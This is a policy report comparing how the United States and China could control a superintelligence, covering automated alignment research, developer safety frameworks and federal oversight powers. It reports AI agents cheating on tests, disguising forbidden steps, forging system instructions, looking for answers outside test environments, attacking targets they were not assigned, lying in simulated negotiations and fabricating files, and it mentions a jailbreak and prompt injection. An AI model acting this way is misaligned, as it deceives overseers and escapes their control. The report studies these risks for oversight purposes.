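For all ten faults, the top-scoring method improved the model on the hidden test. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and held up in nearly all the open-ended audits, in which another AI system tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

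For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each proposing methods. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

The comparison favors the agents because the human researchers had no chance to test and revise their ideas, while each winning automated method was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Still, the agents cost about $4 an hour and the researchers $150. Five agents running for the full 48 hours cost $960, excluding the chips for training, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

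Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, while others imitated the tests in their training data or disguised a forbidden step. None of the cheating produced a winning method. But the monitoring may have missed some cases, and Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that ran the agents, also judged whether each case was cheating. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the agents weren't trying hard to hide it. A more deceptive model might get past a copy of itself.

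Their last experiment is closer to the problem of controlling a superintelligence, because a weaker model had to repair a slightly stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 used only about 2,400 examples, while published recipes for other models use hundreds of thousands. However, it was working directly to raise the model's score on that same audit. The two models also score 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so the experiment provides little evidence about supervising something vastly more capable.

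### What crosses the border

A Chinese developer could use much of this work immediately. Chen and colleagues published their code, and several of the models they repaired are Chinese, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Zhipu's GLM. They also barred the agents from copying the behaviour of a stronger model, so most of the methods train a model on its own answers, and an engineer at Alibaba could apply them to the next Qwen without access to Claude.

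Published work may still reach fewer researchers in the other country than it could. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) shows that American and Chinese AI research drifted apart into two poles over three decades of publications, in both collaboration and citations. The study covers AI research as a whole, and safety research may be an exception, but researchers who rarely cite the other country's papers are probably missing some of them.

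Other advantages in safety research stay with a developer unless somebody steals them or takes them to a new employer. A safety team learns from its failures which repairs stop working on the largest models and which warning signs in a training run turn out to be harmless, and it may never publish these lessons. The developer also keeps its strongest model and its compute for experiments.

Automation would make these last two advantages much larger. Suppose two developers have read all the same papers, but the first, which as things stand would be American, has a stronger model. To use invented numbers, one in 50 attempts by the first developer's agents yields a useful repair, against one in 200 for the second's. If the first can also run sixteen times as many attempts, it will find 64 times as many repairs.

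If China built a superintelligence first, though, it would have the strongest model and the best automated researchers. American labs' experienced staff and unpublished know-how would not help a Chinese lab. A Chinese developer with a stolen model would probably suffer most from lacking them. It would have the results of American alignment training but not the people who knew how to repeat it, and further training might erode those results. Chen and colleagues did not test whether their repairs survive heavy training on other tasks.

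On research alone, the United States would be better placed to control a superintelligence it reached first. Its advantage depends mainly on a few companies and is smaller than the difference in funding suggests, because so much of the research is public.

It also depends on whether a developer can trust its automated researchers. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe three ways that handing alignment research to AI could fail in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. A model that is already misaligned might sabotage the work. The humans and agents might find no solution, but know that they had failed. Or the research might look convincing but contain errors that nobody notices, leading the developer to release a misaligned system it believes is safe. They worry most about the last, because much of alignment research has no clear test of success and human judges can repeatedly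 make the same mistakes.

Anthropic's experiment avoided the difficulty by choosing faults with good tests. Nobody has such a test for whether a superintelligence would turn on its owners once it could. Chen and colleagues also expect some faults to appear only when agents work for days at a time, and half-hour training runs won't reveal those. Capabilities are easier to measure and may improve faster. If a developer in either country relies on automated research, its control methods could therefore fall behind its model's capabilities. American developers have the strongest agents, so they would be tempted to rely on automated research first.

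### Systems smarter than their overseers

Neither country has a method shown to work on a system smarter than its overseers. Alignment training depends on someone recognising good behaviour, which becomes harder when the system's work is too complex to check. Monitoring depends on the system leaving signs that people or weaker models can read. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, became harder to monitor.

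If researchers find a method of control in time, they may well publish it, and both countries could then use it. If they find none, the safest course is to stop, but the developer must first realise that it has failed. The deeper American research could help with this, because people who have spent years looking for hidden faults are more likely to notice that a reassuring result is wrong. Their employer would still have to let them look for faults and believe what they report.

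## How carefully do developers in each country test and restrain their models?

Most leading American developers have put in writing which test results would require them to add safeguards or stop, while most leading Chinese developers have not. The American rules are weaker than they look because each company writes its own, judges whether it has met them and can change them. Chinese companies probably do more testing than they publish.

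### From a threshold to a safeguard

A safety framework is a developer's written policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. For each kind of harm it covers, such as cyberattacks, the developer defines a threshold, which is an ability that would make the harm much more likely or more severe. Testers then try to find out whether a new model has reached the threshold. They have to push the model hard, because one that fails with poor tools may succeed with better ones. If the model has reached the threshold, the developer must put certain safeguards in place before going further, and stop if they aren't good enough. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies, found these parts in all of them. By November 2025 at least 12 companies had a framework, more than twice as many as at the start of the year, according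 to an update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model at Critical could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, so it needs safeguards while OpenAI is still developing it.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. In August, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that the company could not rule out Critical for GPT-6 Astra and had paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model had reached the Critical threshold, and began releasing it two days later.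 The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full abilities, according to Axios in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

The framework's most serious label delayed some work and limited who could use which abilities, but it did not stop the model's release. OpenAI's executives also made the final decision. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven outside experts graded nine developers, recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override its internal safety advisory group. The experts could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the executives' wishes. At Elon Musk's AI company, they found no procedure for how crossing a threshold would affect the decision to release a model. Several American developers have also weakened their pledges to pause.

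Hacking thresholds are also limited because they measure how much a model could help a criminal, while control depends on what the model does without being asked. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra in a full simulation, with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an attack that was not part of its task, on targets outside its assignment. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

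Completing an attack takes skill as well as a tendency to try, so part of the difference between the models may be that Sol tried and failed where Astra succeeded. Either way, the result is bad for a developer trying to keep control. A filter that blocks malicious users may be little help against a model that starts an attack on its own. UK AISI is part of a third country's government and has no obvious stake in whether the United States or China looks better, although it needs a developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. Both models in the test were American, so the test can't show which country's models are safer.

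### What Chinese developers promise and publish

The seventeen Chinese companies that signed the December 2024 pledge promised to set up dedicated safety teams, have testers attack their models to find weaknesses, and protect their data. The promises, as listed in ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다*, do not include a capability threshold at which a company would have to stop. Half a year later, Concordia AI looked at 13 leading Chinese developers. Nine had published technical reports on their models, but only three had disclosed specific safety test results. None had published results on loss of control or on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

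In 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the closest Chinese equivalent of an American framework. A model that crosses a yellow line, which serves as an early warning, needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a red line, which marks intolerable risk, its developer must suspend development, deployment or both. The framework deals with control more directly than OpenAI's hacking thresholds do, because its seven areas of risk include self-replication, strategic deception, AI research without human control, and collusion between AI systems. When the laboratory applied the framework to recent models, none crossed a red line.

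Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) had not published a safety framework of any kind when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, though a company could adopt one at any time.

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. It found a published safety result tied to a specific model for 31, or 3.6%, and only nine of those had the result available by the day of release. The count, reported in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, appears to give a minor variant the same weight as a flagship and includes no American figures for comparison. SemiAnalysis' stronger finding is that no major Chinese developer had published tests of a frontier text model covering hacking, biology and loss of control together. In December 2025,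 Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticized DeepSeek for apparently releasing its V3.2 model without any safety testing.

Chinese developers are more open about the trouble they have during training. Colville reviewed their 2026 technical papers and found DeepSeek the most forthcoming. It described agents that tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems while seeking higher scores. Z.ai reported that its agents had looked for answers outside the test environment. Moonshot wrote that Kimi K3 had crashed its systems in early training, but did not say whether the model also tried to leave its test environment. MiniMax, a smaller competitor, disclosed the least. These papers contain useful engineering detail, but each company chooses what to include, and nothing in them commits the company to do anything the next time.

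ByteDance's new safety department is harder to judge. It covers AI data and safety and ranks alongside the departments that run the company's main products, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. But the department grew out of a data team, and most of its known work is finding, generating, cleaning and grading training data. Good data can make a model better behaved without showing whether it would resist being switched off.

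### The staged release of GLM-5.3

In August 2026 Z.ai made a decision that looked much more like American practice. It announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments, while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports scores that Z.ai published itself. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but came behind both on a test of writing working exploits. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find such flaws.

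Two weeks is enough time to warn the owners of vulnerable software and fix some of the flaws, but the protection ended when Z.ai released the model. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people altered or used the model after that. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models and have set no end date for this requirement. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes the difference as one between temporary and permanent guardrails.

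Z.ai publicly acknowledged a dangerous capability and accepted a delay, which it presented as its own decision. But it has no written threshold, so it isn't committed to doing the same for a stronger model, and outsiders can't check whether it should have waited longer.

### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, bases its index on 37 indicators. Its panel includes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. The overall scores run from 0 to 4.3.

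| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F |
| SpaceXAI (graded as xAI) | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |

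The five American developers' grades average 1.78 and the three Chinese developers' grades average 0.74, but which company reaches superintelligence first could matter more than its country. The gap between Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI is about twice the gap between the two national averages. On these grades, SpaceXAI would start with worse safety practices than Z.ai or Alibaba, both of which are Chinese.

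The index rewards disclosure, so a developer that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing will score badly. Alibaba, DeepSeek and SpaceXAI did not return the institute's questionnaire. The last column is the closest to this report's question. It covers a company's strategy for keeping very advanced systems safe, its monitoring and its technical research, and no company scores above D+ in it.

### Tests of models

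Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests models from 15 developers for risks in hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control. A model's risk index reflects both what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that the highest loss-of-control index of any model rose by 50% in a year, compared with 38% for biology, 31% for hacking and 17% for chemistry. This measure tracks the worst model so far, so it can only go up. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices in all four areas, while the hacking indices of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early and later fell.

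Concordia AI's finding is some of the better evidence that American developers restrain their models more effectively, because the organization has no reason to overrate American models. It is based in Beijing, wrote its framework with a Chinese state-backed laboratory and has a strong incentive to stay on good terms with Chinese developers.

Later results were less encouraging for everyone. Concordia AI found in its report on the first quarter of 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. The second version of the platform, launched in July, recorded risk indices several times higher, with multiple models past a key threshold, though changes to the platform may account for part of the increase. Misuse safeguards probably improved more because developers have a stronger incentive to prevent misuse. A chatbot that helps a user make a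 weapon brings lawsuits and headlines. Teaching it to refuse is also a fairly well understood task, while nobody has an equally good method for dealing with a model that hides its failures.

American assessments of Chinese models are harsher, and they come from people with a stake in the rivalry. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than their American counterparts. CAISI published the same ratio in September 2025, for an older DeepSeek model. An attacker can hide such an instruction in a web page or an email, and the agent may obey it instead of its user. Operators don't control a system that anyone can redirect this way, so the finding is directly relevant to the comparison. But the ratio alone doesn't show how often either country's agents fail, and DeepSeek has released stronger models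 since.

Remler used to work on AI policy at the State Department and now works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank whose technology programme aims to secure America's advantage. Many of the risks he counts, such as Chinese AI helping China's army, would be just as great if the systems obeyed perfectly. He also complains that Western researchers have concentrated on American models and given Chinese developers "a free pass". By June 2026 the US Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months late.

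Narrower tests find smaller differences. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) gives agents 89 computing tasks under five versions of the instructions, leaves the solutions and grading tests within reach, and counts how often an agent looks at them. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 0% to 34.5% of runs, depending on the version, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cheated in 3.4% to 44.9%. When the instructions forbade reading the files, GPT-5.6 Sol never cheated in 88 runs and GLM-5.2 cheated in four. In one run, GLM-5.2 reasoned that it was forbidden to read the files but perhaps not to run them.

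Four cases of cheating by one model and none by the other are weak evidence that the models differ. If both were equally likely to cheat, all four cases would still come from the same model about one time in eight. The wording of the instructions made far more difference than the choice of model.

In September, Alibaba's AI division tested its Qwen3.8 against models from Z.ai, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its test environment to find answers. Alibaba had an interest in making a rival look bad, but, as Colville notes, it also reported that Qwen3.8 made such attempts. It did not measure whether any of the attempts succeeded.

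### Safety as compliance

Chinese developers told Graylin and colleagues that they follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome, which fits the view that they treat safety as a matter of compliance. In the *AI Safety Index*, experts likewise attributed the grades of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek mostly to Chinese regulation. They described a strategy for highly advanced systems that leaves everything to government guidance as "complete passivity".

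CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, likewise wrote in a November 2025 report that foreign evaluations emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT also tests models. Companies register, have their models tested over the summer and receive certificates, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

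These tests can find real dangers. When CAICT examined 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, it rated nine as medium risk and two as high. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and the models refused less than 40% of more sophisticated prompts. Concordia AI notes that CAICT put substantial effort into testing for hacking but still ranked loss of control lower.

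A company that only follows rules can still improve quickly if regulators improve the rules. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, released on September 14, 2026, lists agents that deceive their evaluators, conceal their capabilities and exploit weaknesses in isolated test environments. As SemiAnalysis observed, the framework creates no binding duties tied to what a model can do. If regulators made tests for these behaviors compulsory, even the least interested Chinese developer would have to run them, whereas a voluntary American framework cannot compel an uninterested company to do so.

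Z.ai's delay and DeepSeek's account of its misbehaving agents are also signs of change that, as far as anyone has disclosed, no rule required. In late October, Concordia AI noted steps to curb the use of Moonshot's Kimi for cyberattacks. All of these concern hacking or cheating in training, where a fault can lose the developer money or embarrass it now. For a superintelligence, the most important habit is looking for faults that have not yet done any harm, and no Chinese company has shown much of it in public. Rules can't easily create that habit, because officials can only require tests for dangers that somebody has already thought of.

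### Does censorship teach models to deceive?

Chinese developers must train their models to avoid or reframe subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, even though the models have usually learned a good deal about them from their training data. Some people worry that a model trained to withhold information on one subject will learn to give its overseers the answers they want on other subjects too. If so, Chinese models would be harder to control, and no amount of extra testing could fully solve the problem.

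The first step of this argument has some support. Researchers who audited DeepSeek found that the model often included sensitive material in its written reasoning but omitted or reworded it in its final answer.

The second step, from censorship to deception in general, has much less support. Reuters reporters examined more than 200 documents on Chinese AI agents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 that described deception, self-copying or attempts to get round limits. In one experiment from March 2026, agents bid for a simulated contract, knowing what their product could do and what the customer wanted. Alibaba's and Moonshot's models made at least one false claim in 88% of sessions, and DeepSeek's in 84%. American models gave similar results in the same test, according to The Straits Times' *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*. In another study, 11 agents faced broken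 tools and missing files. Agents running on models from both countries guessed at answers or fabricated files instead of admitting failure, even though they had information showing that the task was impossible.

If censorship made models much more deceptive, the Chinese ones should have stood out in these tests, and they didn't. A small effect could still be hidden, because the models also differ in size, training and ability, and some Chinese models were trained partly on American models' answers. In a better experiment, researchers would take two copies of one model, train one to evade political questions and the other to refuse them openly, and then test both for lying about something unrelated, such as whether a program works.

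American training also teaches models to withhold information, such as how to make methamphetamine. The form that censorship takes probably matters more than its subject, because a model that refuses openly is being honest, unlike one that falsely says there is nothing to tell. Developers in both countries also train models on human approval, which can reward answers that merely sound right. This may explain why American and Chinese models deceive at similar rates.

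Censorship could also weaken control by making a model's written reasoning less reliable. If a regulator or a nervous company wanted the reasoning, as well as the answers, to be free of politically sensitive material, training might teach the model to leave out its real thoughts, and engineers who monitor the reasoning would miss them. The DeepSeek audit suggests that this had not happened in that case, since the sensitive material was still visible in the reasoning. On present evidence, censorship is a poor reason to expect a Chinese superintelligence to be more deceptive than an American one.

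### From today's scores to a superintelligence

A clean test record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A model that cheats on one task in a hundred has a 41% chance of completing 88 tasks without cheating. A superintelligence might carry out millions of tasks, and a single act of sabotage could be enough to end human control. A superintelligence might also detect that it was being tested, in which case a good score would show only that it could identify how its testers wanted it to behave.

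Low rates of dangerous behaviour can also come from a lack of skill. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told Reuters that the Chinese cases were the same warning signs that American laboratories see, "in less capable systems". A superintelligence from either country would be far more capable than any model in these tests, so the current scores of DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT and Claude are a poor guide to how it would behave. The way a company responds to a bad result is more likely to stay the same, because the same people may still be in charge.

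Chinese practice might catch up as Chinese models become more dangerous. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, suggested in September that Chinese developers might have to advance further before they had incidents like the American ones. Z.ai's delay supports this suggestion, since it came when the company had a model capable enough to justify a delay. But a lag in capability can't explain the whole difference. If Chinese models are six to eight months behind, the best of them in June 2026 were about as capable as American models from late 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had safety frameworks at that level of capability, while Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had none.

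An American developer other than SpaceXAI would therefore be more likely to detect a fault in a superintelligence and to have a plan ready for it, though its executives could still overrule that plan. A Chinese developer working as most do now would have to decide what counted as too dangerous while the system was running.

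## Who in the United States could inspect or stop a dangerous system?

If an American developer's executives decide to ignore their own safety plan, few outsiders have the power to stop them. As of early December 2026, no federal law expressly allows an official to halt a model's training because the model is unsafe. Several public bodies can test models, ask questions or restrict who uses a finished product. Some private organizations can also inspect models if the developer allows it.

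An overseer has the best chance of catching a misaligned system if it can examine the system before release, demand information the developer would rather withhold, and order a halt. It also has to be independent enough to do these things when the developer or the president doesn't want it to.

| Body | Sees models before release? | Can demand information? | Can order a halt? | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
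| CAISI and the National Security Agency | if the developer agrees | no | no | both answer to the president |
| Commerce Department's export-control bureau | through CAISI | about exports | of foreign access only | answers to the president |
| Super Intelligence Force | no | no power announced | no | reports to the president |
| Federal Trade Commission | no | yes | through a court | its chairman helps to lead the Force |
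| Congress | no | yes, by subpoena | only by passing a law | opposition majority from January 2027 |
| Federal courts | no | during a lawsuit | if a developer is breaking the law | high |
| California and New York | no | certain reports | no | outside the president's control |
| Auditors and embedded evaluators | if the developer agrees | no | no | depend on the developer for access |

### Government testers

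CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, relies on voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (longform.social, 2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. Meta was not in either group.

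The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that CAISI's tests under these agreements concentrate on hacking, biological risks and chemical weapons. Like OpenAI's hacking thresholds, these tests measure the danger of people misusing a system better than the danger of people losing control of it.

Trump's order of June 2, 2026 gave the government a second way to get access to the laboratories' models. Once the National Security Agency has decided that a model is powerful enough at hacking, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the text of the order, states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026)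 also finds no mandatory testing in it and no government veto over a launch. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes how officials finished the details behind closed doors in August. Outsiders therefore can't judge how demanding the review is.

Government testers get their 30 days shortly before release, which may be too late to control a superintelligence. It could be dangerous during training, or while only its developer's staff were using it. If a company kept its best system for its own research, the review might never begin.

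### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defence against hackers. On June 12, Anthropic received a directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using either model unless the company obtained a licence. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

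The government therefore caused the suspension, although it had not ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans. It acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

A report by Amazon researchers triggered the export controls. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the outcome, then gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit code, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A senior official gave Fox Business a different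 reason for the controls, saying the company had shown "recklessness" in its response to the problem (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became available again the next day.

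So the US government can take a frontier model away from hundreds of millions of people within hours, and at least one developer obeyed while protesting. That should encourage anyone who worries that companies have become too powerful for the government to control. But the power is badly suited to dealing with a loss of control. It restricts foreigners' access, and it stopped Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans. The company's American staff could lawfully have kept using the model and training its successor. The letter also arrived three days after the launch, which would have been too late for a system trying to escape. The case also involved a user tricking the model rather than the model resisting its developer.

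The procedure was improvised too. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the letter had not been reviewed by other departments and did not need to be. He said that the government had assessed the risks itself and pointed to CAISI as the body that does such work. He would not confirm or deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to single companies. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the government's concern. It also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

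Since June, the review has looked less voluntary. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the route in Trump's order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick as writing that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The June order creates no power to approve models, but it leaves in place the powers that departments have under other laws.

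### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 commits developers to more on paper. The companies that signed it voluntarily accepted internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". He has called the Accord "morally binding". A company that broke it would face embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, but no penalty.

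A board committee could still be useful, because directors can overrule or dismiss a chief executive, which no federal agency can do. How useful depends on whether the directors understand what the auditors tell them and whether anyone controls the board. The committee could do little more than advise a founder who holds most of the shareholder votes.

Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) reports that Clayton spent much of his career as a Wall Street lawyer and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. It also reports that he has no background in the technology industry. He is used to supervising powerful companies that know more about their business than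 their regulator does. He told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Trump gave the Force the job of keeping America in the lead, so its officials would have to weigh stopping a dangerous system against their main assignment. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026).

The Super Intelligence Force adopted a charter on October 15 that gives it until about February 12, 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies not to delay reporting such incidents, and one of them, defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for laboratories to report breaches, hacks and similar problems. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026)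 also describes a planned report by the president's science advisers on "model control and accountability", one of the few parts of federal oversight that deal directly with control. The Force's first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, so for now it can mainly coordinate and urge action.

### Regulators and prosecutors

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, can compel companies to produce documents and testimony. In late September an official confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). To stop a company's conduct quickly, the commission would have to persuade a judge that the company was treating people unfairly or deceiving them. A false public claim about safety might qualify, but a reckless training run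 would be much harder to challenge on those grounds if no customer had used the resulting model. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, so the investigation is not very independent of the White House.

The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. It will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, and its founding memorandum focuses on misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Prosecutors could investigate a developer whose AI agents had broken into someone's computers, but only after the break-in.

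### Congress

Congress can force executives to testify under oath, and it will be more willing to do so from January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November, and that their incoming committee chairs have promised investigations and subpoenas. Democrats have not agreed whether to set up a special AI committee, because some of the chairs don't want to lose jurisdiction to it.

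Wiblin suggests in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that legislators ask which models developers are training, how much compute they are using, and whether they have run safety tests with results too embarrassing to publish. Wiblin is campaigning for stronger rules, but he is right that Congress could get these answers without the president's consent. Congress could also give CAISI more money in a budget bill that Trump would find hard to veto.

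A new power to stop a dangerous system would need a law, and legislators have proposed several.

- A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also override state AI laws.
- The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would make developers give the National Security Agency access before a model's release. The agency would have 30 days for its review and could take 30 more. Release would generally depend on following its recommendations, but if the government missed its deadline, the company could go ahead. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes reviews that look for help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.
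- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest. It would stop companies from training any system that uses at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new federal department had staff and safety rules, and would then prohibit superintelligence itself. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could spend up to 20 years in prison, as The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* sets out.

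Only the ban, of the three, would clearly cover a model in training. All three are a long way from becoming law. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were already pressing for a vote on another AI bill in September. Compulsory kill switches have some support in both parties, but Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while the two parties share power. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. If every Democrat voted to override, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

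### Courts

Federal judges are the most independent people on this list, but they can act only when someone brings them a case. So far they have been asked more often to restrain the government than a developer. In February 2026, after a contract dispute, Trump banned federal agencies from using Claude, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the ban in March and called it retaliation for protected speech, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*. On April 8, a federal appeals court in Washington refused Anthropic's request to suspend the label while the case there continued, as News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports.

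This matters for control because the same administration sent the June letter to the same company two months later, and outsiders could not easily tell whether officials were worried about the model or angry with its maker. Judicial review makes it harder for a government to use safety as a pretext, which may make developers more willing to share bad news with it. But review also lets a developer delay a fully justified halt. Anthropic complied with the June letter and negotiated, but another company might sue immediately.

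### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, does the most to oversee the risk of developers losing control of their systems. It applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, ten times the threshold in the proposed federal ban. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and comply with it. Doing so was previously voluntary. A company can still change its framework if it publishes its reasons.

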